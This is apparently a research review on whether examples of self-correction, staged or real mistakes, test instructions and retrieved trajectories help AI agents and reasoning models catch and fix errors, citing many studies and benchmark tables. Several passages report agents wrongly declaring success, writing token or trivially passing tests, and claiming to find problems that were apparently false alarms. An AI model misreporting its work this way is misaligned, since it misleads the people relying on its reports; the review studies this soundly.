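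Sun, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*, used mistakes to choose the examples. They collected questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, told it that its answers were wrong until it corrected them, and had it write out a clean solution. Only the clean solution went into the prompt. On three benchmarks, these examples gave an average accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 71.4% for examples that the model had got right the first time and 68.4% for wrong examples left uncorrected. Mistakes are therefore useful partly because they help identify problems that are hard for the model but that it can solve. A prompt author could use an agent's failures to choose examples in the same way, without including the failures in the prompt.

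### Staged mistakes and real ones

The demonstration prepares an agent for a staged mistake in `parse_date` that a capable agent probably wouldn't make. Such an agent would use the standard date library from the start, which rejects 31 February. It might instead misread a date in a file from an American supplier, where the month comes first, and take 05/03 as 5 March rather than 3 May. That error wouldn't cause a crash, and the test with 31 February would still pass.

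Researchers call a model's own mistake an on-policy error, because in reinforcement learning a model's way of choosing what to do is called its policy. The evidence that staged errors are a poor substitute comes from training, so it applies to prompts only by analogy.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems, told it there might be an error, and let it answer again. They then trained the model on several kinds of recorded corrections.

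| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

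None of this training made the model much better at fixing its errors. The share of answers that went from wrong to right never exceeded 5.4%. Where the second answer improved, the model had mostly learned not to change right answers, and in the last row it had stopped changing its answers at all.

Kumar and colleagues also tracked the model's corrections during training. It became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training had changed the model's mistakes, so the recorded ones no longer matched them. A demonstration built from an agent's failures could go out of date in the same way when the developer switches to a newer model.

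The proposed remedy, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning to train the model on its own fresh attempts. The untrained model had lost 11.2 percentage points between its first and second answers. After training, it gained about four, an improvement of 15.6 points.

The table is also relevant to how many demonstrations should contain a mistake. The model trained only on successful corrections changed 19.6% of its answers from right to wrong. Adding cases in which the first answer was right and stayed right cut this to 2.2%. An agent could similarly infer from a prompt with only faulty drafts that every draft needs changing, so it seems sensible to include a demonstration in which the check passes and the agent stops. Too many such demonstrations might have the opposite effect, as in the last row.

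### Can staged mistakes ever work?

Training on staged mistakes has sometimes worked. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The usual mistake in these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the values it depends on are known. The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind into the training solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. The models learned from these solutions even when each step had a 50% chance of being preceded by an error. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. Inserting a later step of the same solution too early, a cruder way to stage mistakes, worked nearly as well.

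These staged mistakes were the kind the models made, and training included them from the start. When Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on flawless solutions and lightly fine-tuned it on the material with mistakes, adjusting a small number of weights, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Full fine-tuning on a large amount of that material did work. If light fine-tuning can't add the skill, a prompt probably can't either.

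They also found that the models did not pick up the habit of making mistakes. With an error rate of 20% in the training data, a model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the right move at each step was still the most likely one in that data. This reassurance doesn't extend to a prompt with two demonstrations that both start from a faulty draft, because every draft in it is wrong.

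Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) report the clearest failure of staged mistakes in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models on step-by-step solutions for multiplying four-digit numbers and completing 4×4 Sudoku grids. In a fifth of the solutions, they replaced some steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They designed the training to teach the models the admission and the correction without teaching them to produce the error.

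Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. To find out why, the researchers gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error and examined what they wrote next. Some errors were deliberate, and others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions, so they were the sort of error the model makes naturally.

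| Model and task | Staged errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, where recognition held up best, correction still fell from 99% to 40%. After flagging a mistake, the model often repeated the same wrong step. This happened in a quarter of its failures to correct a natural error, and Wu and colleagues write that models which recognised an error without fixing it nearly always repeated it. They suggest that a model may learn to judge a step without learning to use that judgement to change its calculation.

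The staged errors were realistic in content. For 100 natural errors from each model, the researchers drew 10,000 staged errors at the same point in the solution, and between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit. But staged errors can occur anywhere in a solution, often at steps the model would have got right. A natural error occurs where the model rates the wrong step as likely, and it may rate that step just as likely when it checks its work.

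This makes the problem harder for prompt writers, because a demonstration is always about an earlier task. It can match the type of mistake the agent makes, but not the circumstances of its next mistake. Matching the type was not enough for these small models.

### Learning from one's own drafts

Luo and colleagues designed a training method, student-conditioned verification distillation, with this mismatch in mind. A strong model checks and repairs drafts written by the weaker model being trained. Ordinarily, the strong model solves tasks from start to finish, and the weaker one is trained to imitate the whole record. That record contains checks and repairs only of the strong model's drafts, which have different mistakes from the weaker model's own.

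The researchers told the strong model, GLM-5.2, to verify the draft, fix any defects and check again. They deleted this instruction from the records before training the weaker model, so that it would learn to do these things unprompted. They kept drafts that were already right, as examples of how to check good work and stop.

They compared the two approaches on the same tasks, with the same number of records. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

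| Model and benchmark | Before training | Imitating whole records | Continuing from own drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

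Training on the models' own drafts beat imitating whole records by 4.49 to 8.61 percentage points on TerminalBench2.1. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs from real software projects and uses a different scaffold. Imitating whole records made all three models worse on that benchmark, in one case by 26 points.

These comparisons change more than the source of the mistakes. When the weaker model imitates a whole record, it also learns how the strong model writes drafts, and the strong model had no special instruction to verify. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test on the 9-billion-parameter model, in which the strong model always wrote the checks and repairs and only the source of the drafts varied. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 33.3% of tasks after training on its own drafts, 31.5% and 31.8% with drafts from two larger models from its family,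 and 29.2% with drafts from GLM-5.2, the strong model. Its own drafts therefore beat the strong model's by about four points, or between three and four tasks out of 89. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs using the larger family models' drafts varied by more than the gap between their averages and 33.3%. The source of the mistakes probably mattered, but less than the main comparison suggests.

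Better correction accounted for only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three models, first drafts became 5.5 points more accurate after training, although the models had never trained on writing drafts. The net gain from work after the draft grew by 7.2 points, but the published breakdown doesn't show how much of that came from detection and how much from repair.

*ReTerm* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a stronger model continues from a terminal agent's failed attempt and the agent trains on roughly 10,000 of these recoveries. The researchers threw out recoveries that kept repeating an unsuccessful command. Such repetition would be a bad habit to demonstrate in a prompt too.

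### Prompts built from an agent's own failures

If the same thing holds for prompts, a developer should take mistakes from the agent's records instead of inventing them. The most useful runs would be those in which the agent's own check passed but the work turned out to be wrong, because they contain mistakes the agent doesn't catch unaided. For the American dates, the demonstration would keep the agent's real draft and its easy test. A person or a stronger model would then add a check that exposes the mistake, followed by the repair. The check could be to look for a date in the file that only makes sense with the month first.

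Li and colleagues come closest to testing this, though on question answering, not agent tasks. They ran a model several times on each training question and kept a wrong answer only if every attempt had failed, which filtered out occasional errors. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, corrected and explained each mistake. For each new question, they then retrieved the three most similar entries from a collection of these mistakes and the model's correct answers.

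Retrieving only right answers raised GPT-3.5's average from 61.2% to 65.0%, and including the mistakes raised it to 66.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 64.2%, 65.9% and 68.2%. Including each model's own mistakes therefore helped, but for GPT-3.5 most of the gain came from having relevant examples. The researchers didn't try substituting another model's mistakes, so the results can't show that the mistakes had to be the model's own.

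They also found that the mistakes need editing. In one version, GPT-3.5 retried only the questions it had got wrong according to the answer key. It solved 68.6% of a set of hard arithmetic problems when the examples contained edited mistakes, 64.2% when they contained none, and 63.2% when they contained unedited ones. The unedited wrong answers were long and often contained several errors. The edited ones kept the wrong final answer but left out everything unrelated to the main error. An agent's trajectory is far longer than a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, so it would need even more cutting.

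*RoboARCade* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed all five of its attempts at one task. With a prompt written from those failures, it succeeded in three of only five new trials. The prompt may also have helped by describing the task better, which a person could have done without studying the failures.

Other work suggests that keeping failures in the context can do harm. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that failed actions left in an agent's context lower its later success on ALFWorld's household tasks by more than the extra length alone would. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context can mislead models even on questions they would normally answer with confidence. Both papers concern failures within the current task or conversation, whereas a demonstration labels its failure and corrects it. Still, a real mistake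 is one the model was inclined to write, and showing it again might strengthen that inclination.

Turning failures into written warnings avoids showing the mistake in full. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model read failed runs on similar tasks, with a few successful runs for contrast, and write rules about what not to do and why. *Sentry* (2026) examined a system that keeps a playbook of lessons permanently in the agent's prompt, building the playbook on 50 tasks and testing it on 50 others. But on average, the lessons about failures did more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. The researchers recommend showing a lesson only after the agent has run into the failure it covers, and only if the recovery it describes has been shown to work.

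Choosing the right lesson requires diagnosing the failure, which adds a step that can go wrong. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) sorts an agent's failures by type and supplies help only for the diagnosed type. On ALFWorld, this was as accurate as trying the whole library of remedies, with far fewer options to search. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) finds that the value of a failed run depends on how the agent interprets it, and recommends keeping the original evidence with the lesson. A demonstration that includes the real test output already does this.

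Even a correct lesson may not stop the mistake from coming back. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent through 500 tasks while the system added lessons from the agent's failures. The agent failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure. The study had no comparison run without lessons, so the lessons may still have prevented some mistakes. In *RoboARCade*, after the agent had received help from earlier runs, most of its remaining failures were cases in which it wrongly declared success. The agent had learned more from its past attempts about doing the task than about checking whether the task was done.

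## Do examples or instructions make acting agents check better?

A direct test would run the same agent with and without correction demonstrations in its prompt, then count how many wrong candidates its checks exposed. There seems to be no published test of this kind, although one may exist. Luo and colleagues had most of the tools for one, because their replay method scores detection and repair separately, but they never varied the examples in the prompt. The closest evidence comes from agents given other kinds of examples or instructions about testing. Nearly all of it measures tasks completed rather than errors caught.

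### Early agents worked from examples

Agent prompts have included whole trajectories since at least *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's PaLM model a few records of people solving similar tasks. Each record combined written thoughts with actions and their results, a layout that became standard for building agents. To test whether the thoughts mattered, the researchers deleted them from the records and ran the agent again.

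The agent solved 71% of ALFWorld's household tasks with the best of six prompts that included thoughts, and 45% with the best of six that didn't. Even with the worst prompt that included thoughts, it solved 48%. In WebShop's simulated store, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. The gap was much smaller on HotpotQA, where the agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia (27.4% with thoughts and 25.7% without).

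The thoughts in the ALFWorld examples split the goal into steps, kept track of progress and guessed where an object might be, but they didn't demonstrate correction. The HotpotQA examples did include a little recovery, such as trying another search term after a search found nothing useful. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the agent got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search had returned nothing useful. The examples of rewording a search evidently didn't make the model good at recovering from a bad one.

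In *Reflexion* (2023), the model uses a pass-or-fail result or a score to write a short reflection on a failed attempt, which it reads during its next attempt. Success rates rose by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld over 12 rounds, by 20 points on HotpotQA, and by up to 11 points on Python problems. But the agent received the result from outside, so it didn't have to detect the failure itself. The reflections also came from its own earlier attempts, whereas a demonstration in the prompt usually shows somebody else's work on a different task. *SWE-agent* (2024), a software engineering agent, also included a demonstration in its prompt.

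### What the examples were really doing

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether ReAct's thoughts were responsible for its performance. They returned to ALFWorld with newer models and changed the two examples in the prompt. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, out of 134 for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others.

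| What the two examples contained | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct's thoughts, spread through the record | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| The same thoughts, gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| A stock phrase instead of the thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, each explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
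| ReAct's thoughts, but from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

For the three GPT models, a phrase with no information about the task worked about as well as ReAct's thoughts, or better. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little. That is fair for the GPT models but not for Claude, which was the most successful of the four with the original prompt and lost almost half of its successes with the uninformative phrase.

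The rows with failed actions come closest to testing correction demonstrations. The researchers inserted two invalid actions into each example, such as putting down a bottle that the agent wasn't holding. The game replied "Nothing happens" and the example continued. In the explained version, a thought then gave the reason for the failure.

These examples also left out ReAct's advice about what to do next, so comparing them with the first row tests two changes at once. The stock phrase is a better comparison because it also gives no such advice. Examples with failed actions beat it in all four models, by 6 to 23 points. Explaining the failures never did better than leaving them unexplained, which agrees with what Alazraki and colleagues found in mathematics. However, the stock phrase may itself have lowered scores, and the 13-point difference for GPT-4 is only eight tasks.

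The result is encouraging, but it concerns recovering from errors more than checking for them. The game displayed every failure as it happened, so the examples never showed a search for an unnoticed error. The study also reports only task completion, and its models are at least two generations old.

### How close the example has to be

Success rates fell sharply when both examples came from another type of household task, even though the game was the same and the tasks shared most of their actions. Commands missing from the examples can't fully explain the drop. Heating an object involves picking it up and putting it somewhere, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at simply putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0% when the examples showed heating. Its success at moving two objects fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed moving one.

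Including examples of other tasks hurt performance less as long as the prompt also had a matching example. Models that could fit six examples in their context, one for each type of task, did about as well with them as with the original two.

The `parse_date` demonstration might have been useless to agents of that generation for booking flights. Current models may transfer a way of working between tasks more easily, but this study can't show whether they do. It also had no condition without examples, so it doesn't show whether a badly matched demonstration is worse than none.

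### Retrieving examples for each task

Letting the scaffold choose the examples is one answer to the matching problem. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), the agent starts with a few human-written trajectories, attempts a set of training tasks and stores every trajectory that succeeds. On a new task, the scaffold retrieves the stored passages most similar to the agent's goal, then searches again at every step using the goal, the plan and the agent's latest reasoning.

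Success rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on the Wordcraft benchmark, and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, which involves database queries. The gain on ALFWorld was larger than the gain from replacing GPT-4o mini with the bigger GPT-4o.

Some successful trajectories turned out to be bad examples. They contained poor decisions that happened not to matter the first time, and the agent failed when it followed them on other tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each trajectory by how the agent did when it had that trajectory as an example:

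score = sum of (outcome × times retrieved) ÷ sum of (times retrieved)

The sums cover every task for which the scaffold retrieved the trajectory, and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the scaffold retrieves a trajectory four times during a task that succeeds and once during a task that fails. The trajectory's score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The score measures only association, since easy tasks would raise the score of any trajectory used on them. Selecting better examples and collections of examples raised the success rate on ALFWorld to 93%.

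The same problem could affect checking. If an agent skips its tests but happens to be right, its trajectory still counts as successful, and a scaffold that selects trajectories only by outcome would give it to other agents as an example.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks such as sending emails and making payments through nine simulated apps. A model attempted the training tasks, and a program checked each solution. The model then retried the tasks it had failed, using the solved ones as examples, until more than 95% had a solution.

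Adding the trajectory of the most similar task to the prompt raised success by 29 points over a prompt with no examples. A fixed, hand-written trajectory raised it by only 13 points, so more than half of the benefit came from choosing an example to fit the task. When the prompt had room for several trajectories, choosing a set that together covered the necessary steps worked better than choosing the ones that were individually most similar.

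Each additional trajectory added roughly 100,000 tokens of processing, because the model processes it again at every step. Gupta and colleagues also tried short snippets. After each step, the scaffold searches for a stored thought similar to the agent's latest one and adds a few steps from around it to the end of the prompt, where they stay for only one step. Snippets improved performance with almost no extra tokens, and combining them with a whole trajectory worked best.

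Snippets might suit checking particularly well because they arrive at the end of the context when they're needed, whereas self-conditioning could weaken an example at the top of a long run. If the agent thinks "the script is finished", the closest match might be the point where an earlier agent finished a script and tested it. Neither study tried using snippets to prompt checking.

Both studies measured task success, not whether agents checked their work. Some of the stored trajectories probably included a mistake that the agent noticed and fixed, so they would have demonstrated self-correction by accident, but neither study separated these from runs without mistakes. The gains could have come entirely from learning which app function to call. Sarukkai and colleagues also left out failed trajectories, because it's hard to tell which parts of a failed run an agent should imitate.

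### Asking for more tests

Instructions use fewer tokens than examples, and there is better evidence about their effects. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They told two models that often wrote no test files to write at least one, and told two models that nearly always wrote test files not to write any.

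| Model | Added instruction | Tasks where behaviour changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

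One instruction raised the number of tasks on which GPT-5.2 wrote test files from 12 to 478, but the number of tasks it solved did not change. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed without the instruction and failed 27 that it had solved. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so much of this variation could be due to chance. None of the four changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant.

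The experiment shows that a developer can get an agent to produce far more tests without getting noticeably more correct work. Testing may still be useful, though, because an agent forbidden to write test files could run the project's existing tests or try something on the command line. Kimi and DeepSeek also solved slightly fewer tasks after the instruction, and the data are compatible with a loss of as much as 6.4 percentage points for Kimi.

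The contents of the test files help explain why. They had many more statements that printed a value than assertions, which compare a value with a requirement and report a mismatch. A reader can spot an error in a printed value only if they know what it should have been. For tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files averaged about 20 of these print statements and 5 assertions.

Most of the assertions checked for one exact value. The least common category, which covers ranges, approximate values and expected errors, made up 3.5% to 9.2% of assertions, depending on the model. The test that catches the bug in `parse_date` belongs to this category because it expects an error.

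The tests can also be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) checked tests written for software bugs against the accepted fixes. A test meant to reproduce a bug had to fail on the faulty program and pass on the fixed one, and a test of existing behaviour always had to pass. When models wrote tests without special guidance, only 13% met this standard. The paper's more guided method raised this to between 23% and 46%. The paper reports that even imperfect tests helped to solve more tasks, so better tests may help where extra ones don't.

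### Instruction files

Many developers put standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which the scaffold loads at the start of each task. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, with and without these files, on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written them. It also tested model-generated files on these tasks and on 300 from SWE-bench.

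The agents followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Yet the developers' files raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the other tasks, which could also be chance. They raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the other tasks.

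Here too, agents tested more but didn't clearly solve more tasks. The evidence is less direct than Chen's because the files also contained style rules, descriptions of the code and other material, any of which might have offset a benefit from testing. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the descriptions didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. They recommend limiting the files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

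A second study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), gave agents either the whole file or a hint for retrieving relevant pages. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both studies' findings as null or conflicting.

### Naming a technique

Asking for a particular kind of test might work where a vague request for tests fails. In 2026, a programmer tried this by having OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write a Rust implementation of the compression format Zstd. The prompt included one of 25 short additions, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Make no mistakes", or no addition. The programmer ran each version 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a much higher setting, then counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

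No addition to the prompt was far ahead, and the plain prompt did better than average. Test-driven development (writing tests before the code) and differential testing (comparing separate implementations of the same thing) did worse than average. Verus, a tool for proving that code is correct, scored lowest. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above the plain prompt, but the agents behaved no differently, so this was probably luck. Most of the differences were too small for the exact ranking to mean much.

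The agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the technique. When told to fuzz the program (test it with large numbers of random inputs), they mostly sent random bytes that the program rejected at once. They generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and found real bugs in five of those.

Test-driven development changed the order of work. In 67 of 160 runs, the agent had a failing test before it wrote the main code, which never happened with the plain prompt. Agents also wrote about twice as many tests, but many were too easy to pass. For instance, Zstd sometimes splits data into four streams, and agents tested this with four identical streams, so the test would pass even if the program mixed them up.

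Another addition asked the agents to audit their finished code. They did so in 152 runs, and in 151 of those they reported finding a problem and changing something. This version had the best score at high effort but a below-average score at medium effort, so most of the reported problems can't have been causing failures on the hidden tests, and some may have been false alarms.

A separate five-point guide, which the programmer had written in a couple of minutes, scored highest overall. It told agents to list likely mistakes before starting, then, for each one, choose a check that would give a different result if they had made that mistake. The guide still didn't work reliably. In one run, the agent identified reading bits in the wrong order as a risk and wrote a test for it, but chose data that reads the same in both directions. Longer guides did no better. The official guide to one testing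 library raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at high effort without improving correctness.

### What an example could add

The agents in these experiments tested their work when told to, and they could often say where mistakes were likely. They were much worse at choosing tests that would expose those mistakes. An instruction can describe such a test in general terms, as the five-point guide did, but an example can show a useless check next to a useful one.

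Take the American supplier's file again, with a `parse_date` that expects the day first. A short example could begin at the moment the agent thinks it has finished:

```
The function is written. Before handing it over:

An agent reading a supplier's dates may mistake the month for the day, because the supplier may put the month first. Testing 05/05/2024 is a weak check because it gives the same answer in either order. A better check uses 05/25/2024 from the supplier's file, where 25 can only be the day.

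> parse_date("05/25/2024")
ValueError

FAILED CHECK     This is a real date, so the function should accept it.
                 The draft has the day and month in the wrong order.
```

The example shows when to run the check, which the instruction "test your work" doesn't specify. It also shows how to interpret the result. In the original demonstration, a ValueError meant that the function had correctly rejected an impossible date, but here it means that the function is broken. An agent that had learned only to look for a ValueError would misread this result.

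The example may not help much more than the instruction. The agent that tested reversed bits with symmetrical data had already read the principle in the five-point guide. An example about dates may not help it see the same flaw in a test of a compression program, especially if matching the example to the task matters as much for current models as it did for those of 2024. Retrieval could supply a closer example if someone has collected trajectories in which a check caught a real error. A developer who knows which check the agent keeps missing could instead name it in an instruction, which would be shorter than an example.

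## Do examples still help models trained to reason?

Reasoning models already draft, check and backtrack while they think, so they gain less from examples of self-correction, and such examples can also make their answers worse. In the most direct experiment so far, worked examples made reasoning models less accurate on hard mathematics and science questions, and three examples lowered accuracy more than one did.

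### Showing one reasoning model another's reasoning

Developers had noticed that reasoning models often scored lower when the prompt included worked examples. One possible reason was that the usual examples came from weaker models, so Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried better ones in *From Harm to Help*. They searched a collection of 114,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning for the problems most similar to each test question, and put up to three of them in the prompt.

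The evaluation covered five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Three came from the Qwen3 family, and the other two were distilled from R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its output. The models answered the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. On both tests, every model did worse with examples than without them.

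| Test | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

On a 30-question test, 6 points is about two questions and 35 points is about ten. Unfamiliar style can't explain the distilled models' losses, because those models were trained on R1's reasoning.

This comes close to testing examples of self-correction, since R1's reasoning often includes the kind of rechecking that Lu and colleagues counted. A typical R1 example would show the model rechecking a step and trying it again. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the same examples with the rechecking removed, so their result shows only that the examples as a whole did harm. The rechecking may have contributed little to that harm.

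The length of the examples may also account for some of the 35-point loss. On AIME, the reasoning in each example averaged about 6,100 tokens, forty times the length of the question the model had to answer. The paper gives a maximum context of 32,000 tokens, which normally has to hold both the prompt and the model's output. Three average examples with their written answers would fill about 21,000 tokens, leaving about 11,000 for the model's own reasoning, so models may have run out of room. A single example would have left about 25,000 tokens, so the loss from one example is harder to explain this way.

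### Copying the details and missing the method

Wang and colleagues read failed answers and named two causes. The first is that a model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies its steps.

In their illustration, the test question is about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also uses the digits 1 to 8, but asks for two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible. Its reasoning splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model copied this idea and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. According to the researchers, it ignored the requirements for divisibility by 22, which are an even last digit and a difference between the two sums that is a multiple of 11.

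The illustration is weaker than it looks, because the copied conclusion is true. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be both even and a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, which is impossible, so both sums must be 18. The model seems to have copied the conclusion without deriving it, and its real mistake was overlooking the last digit.

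The second cause is that a model fails to apply an example's strategy to a new question. One example handles a rule about who may sit next to whom by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. The test question, about 16 chairs in a row, says that nobody may have a neighbour on both sides. Listing the forbidden patterns would have worked here too, and would have shown that they are groups of three chairs. The model skipped this step and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which is a stricter rule.

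These are selected cases, and the researchers don't report how many failures each cause accounts for. A developer can still see both risks in the `parse_date` demonstration. Suppose an agent with that demonstration in its prompt has to read the American supplier's file, where the month comes first. The agent might copy the example's date format, the one detail that doesn't apply. If it then tests only 31 February, it has missed the lesson about choosing a test that the draft might fail.

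Retrieving similar examples helped the AppWorld agents that Gupta and colleagues studied, which seems to contradict this result. The tasks may explain the difference. Similar requests to a payment app probably need the same function calls, so copying them works, whereas competition questions with similar wording may need quite different solutions.

### Taking the lesson and hiding the example

Examples can mislead a model while it reasons, and again when it turns its reasoning into an answer. Wang and colleagues write this as:

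P(reasoning, answer | question, examples) = P(reasoning | question, examples) × P(answer | question, reasoning, examples)

They first tried a quick fix to the second part. The model wrote its reasoning with an example in the prompt, then answered from only the question and that reasoning. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in place but still lower than with no example, apparently because the example had already made the reasoning worse.

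Their fuller method, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the worked solution away from the model while it reasons about the new question:

1. **Compare.** The model sees the example's question and the new question, without the example's solution, and describes how they are alike and how they differ. For the chairs, it might write that both restrict neighbours, but one forbids pairs and the other forbids threes.
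2. **Extract the lesson.** The model now reads the example's solution and writes down the techniques likely to carry over. The prompt tells it not to solve the new question yet.
3. **Withhold the example and reason.** The worked solution disappears from the prompt, and the model reasons about the new question with the extracted lesson to guide it.
4. **Solve.** The model writes its final answer from the new question and its own reasoning.

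The second step resembles LEAP's written principles, except that the model writes a new lesson for every question. A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds of self-checking after the third step. In each round, the model suggests possible faults in its reasoning, such as a calculation error or an unstated assumption, along with a way to check for them. It then picks the most promising suggestion and revises.

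The table compares these methods with two that use no retrieved examples: Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, and a vote among 32 separate attempts. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Test and model | Question only | Self-Refine | Insight-to-Solve | I2S+ | Vote among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
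| AIME, R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.9 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 7B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-distilled 14B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 |

Insight-to-Solve turned a loss into a gain of 4 to 6 points on AIME and up to 2 points on GPQA. With self-checking, the gains were about 7 to 10 points on AIME and 3 to 4 points on GPQA.

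It is much less clear that the examples caused the improvement. The method gives the model several passes at each question, and extra passes help even without examples. Self-Refine beat the basic version of Insight-to-Solve in four of the six rows. The vote among 32 attempts, which the researchers consider roughly comparable to I2S+ in the number of calls, beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models. A vote among only three attempts did slightly worse than the basic method. The experiments don't include a version with the same steps and no example, so they show that the method makes examples safe to use but only suggest that the examples help.

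Wang and colleagues also tried the basic method on two of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 rose from 34% to 48% on AIME, but it isn't a reasoning model, and the method may have helped mainly by making it think longer. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME, or four more correct answers over five runs of the test, and 1.7 points on GPQA.

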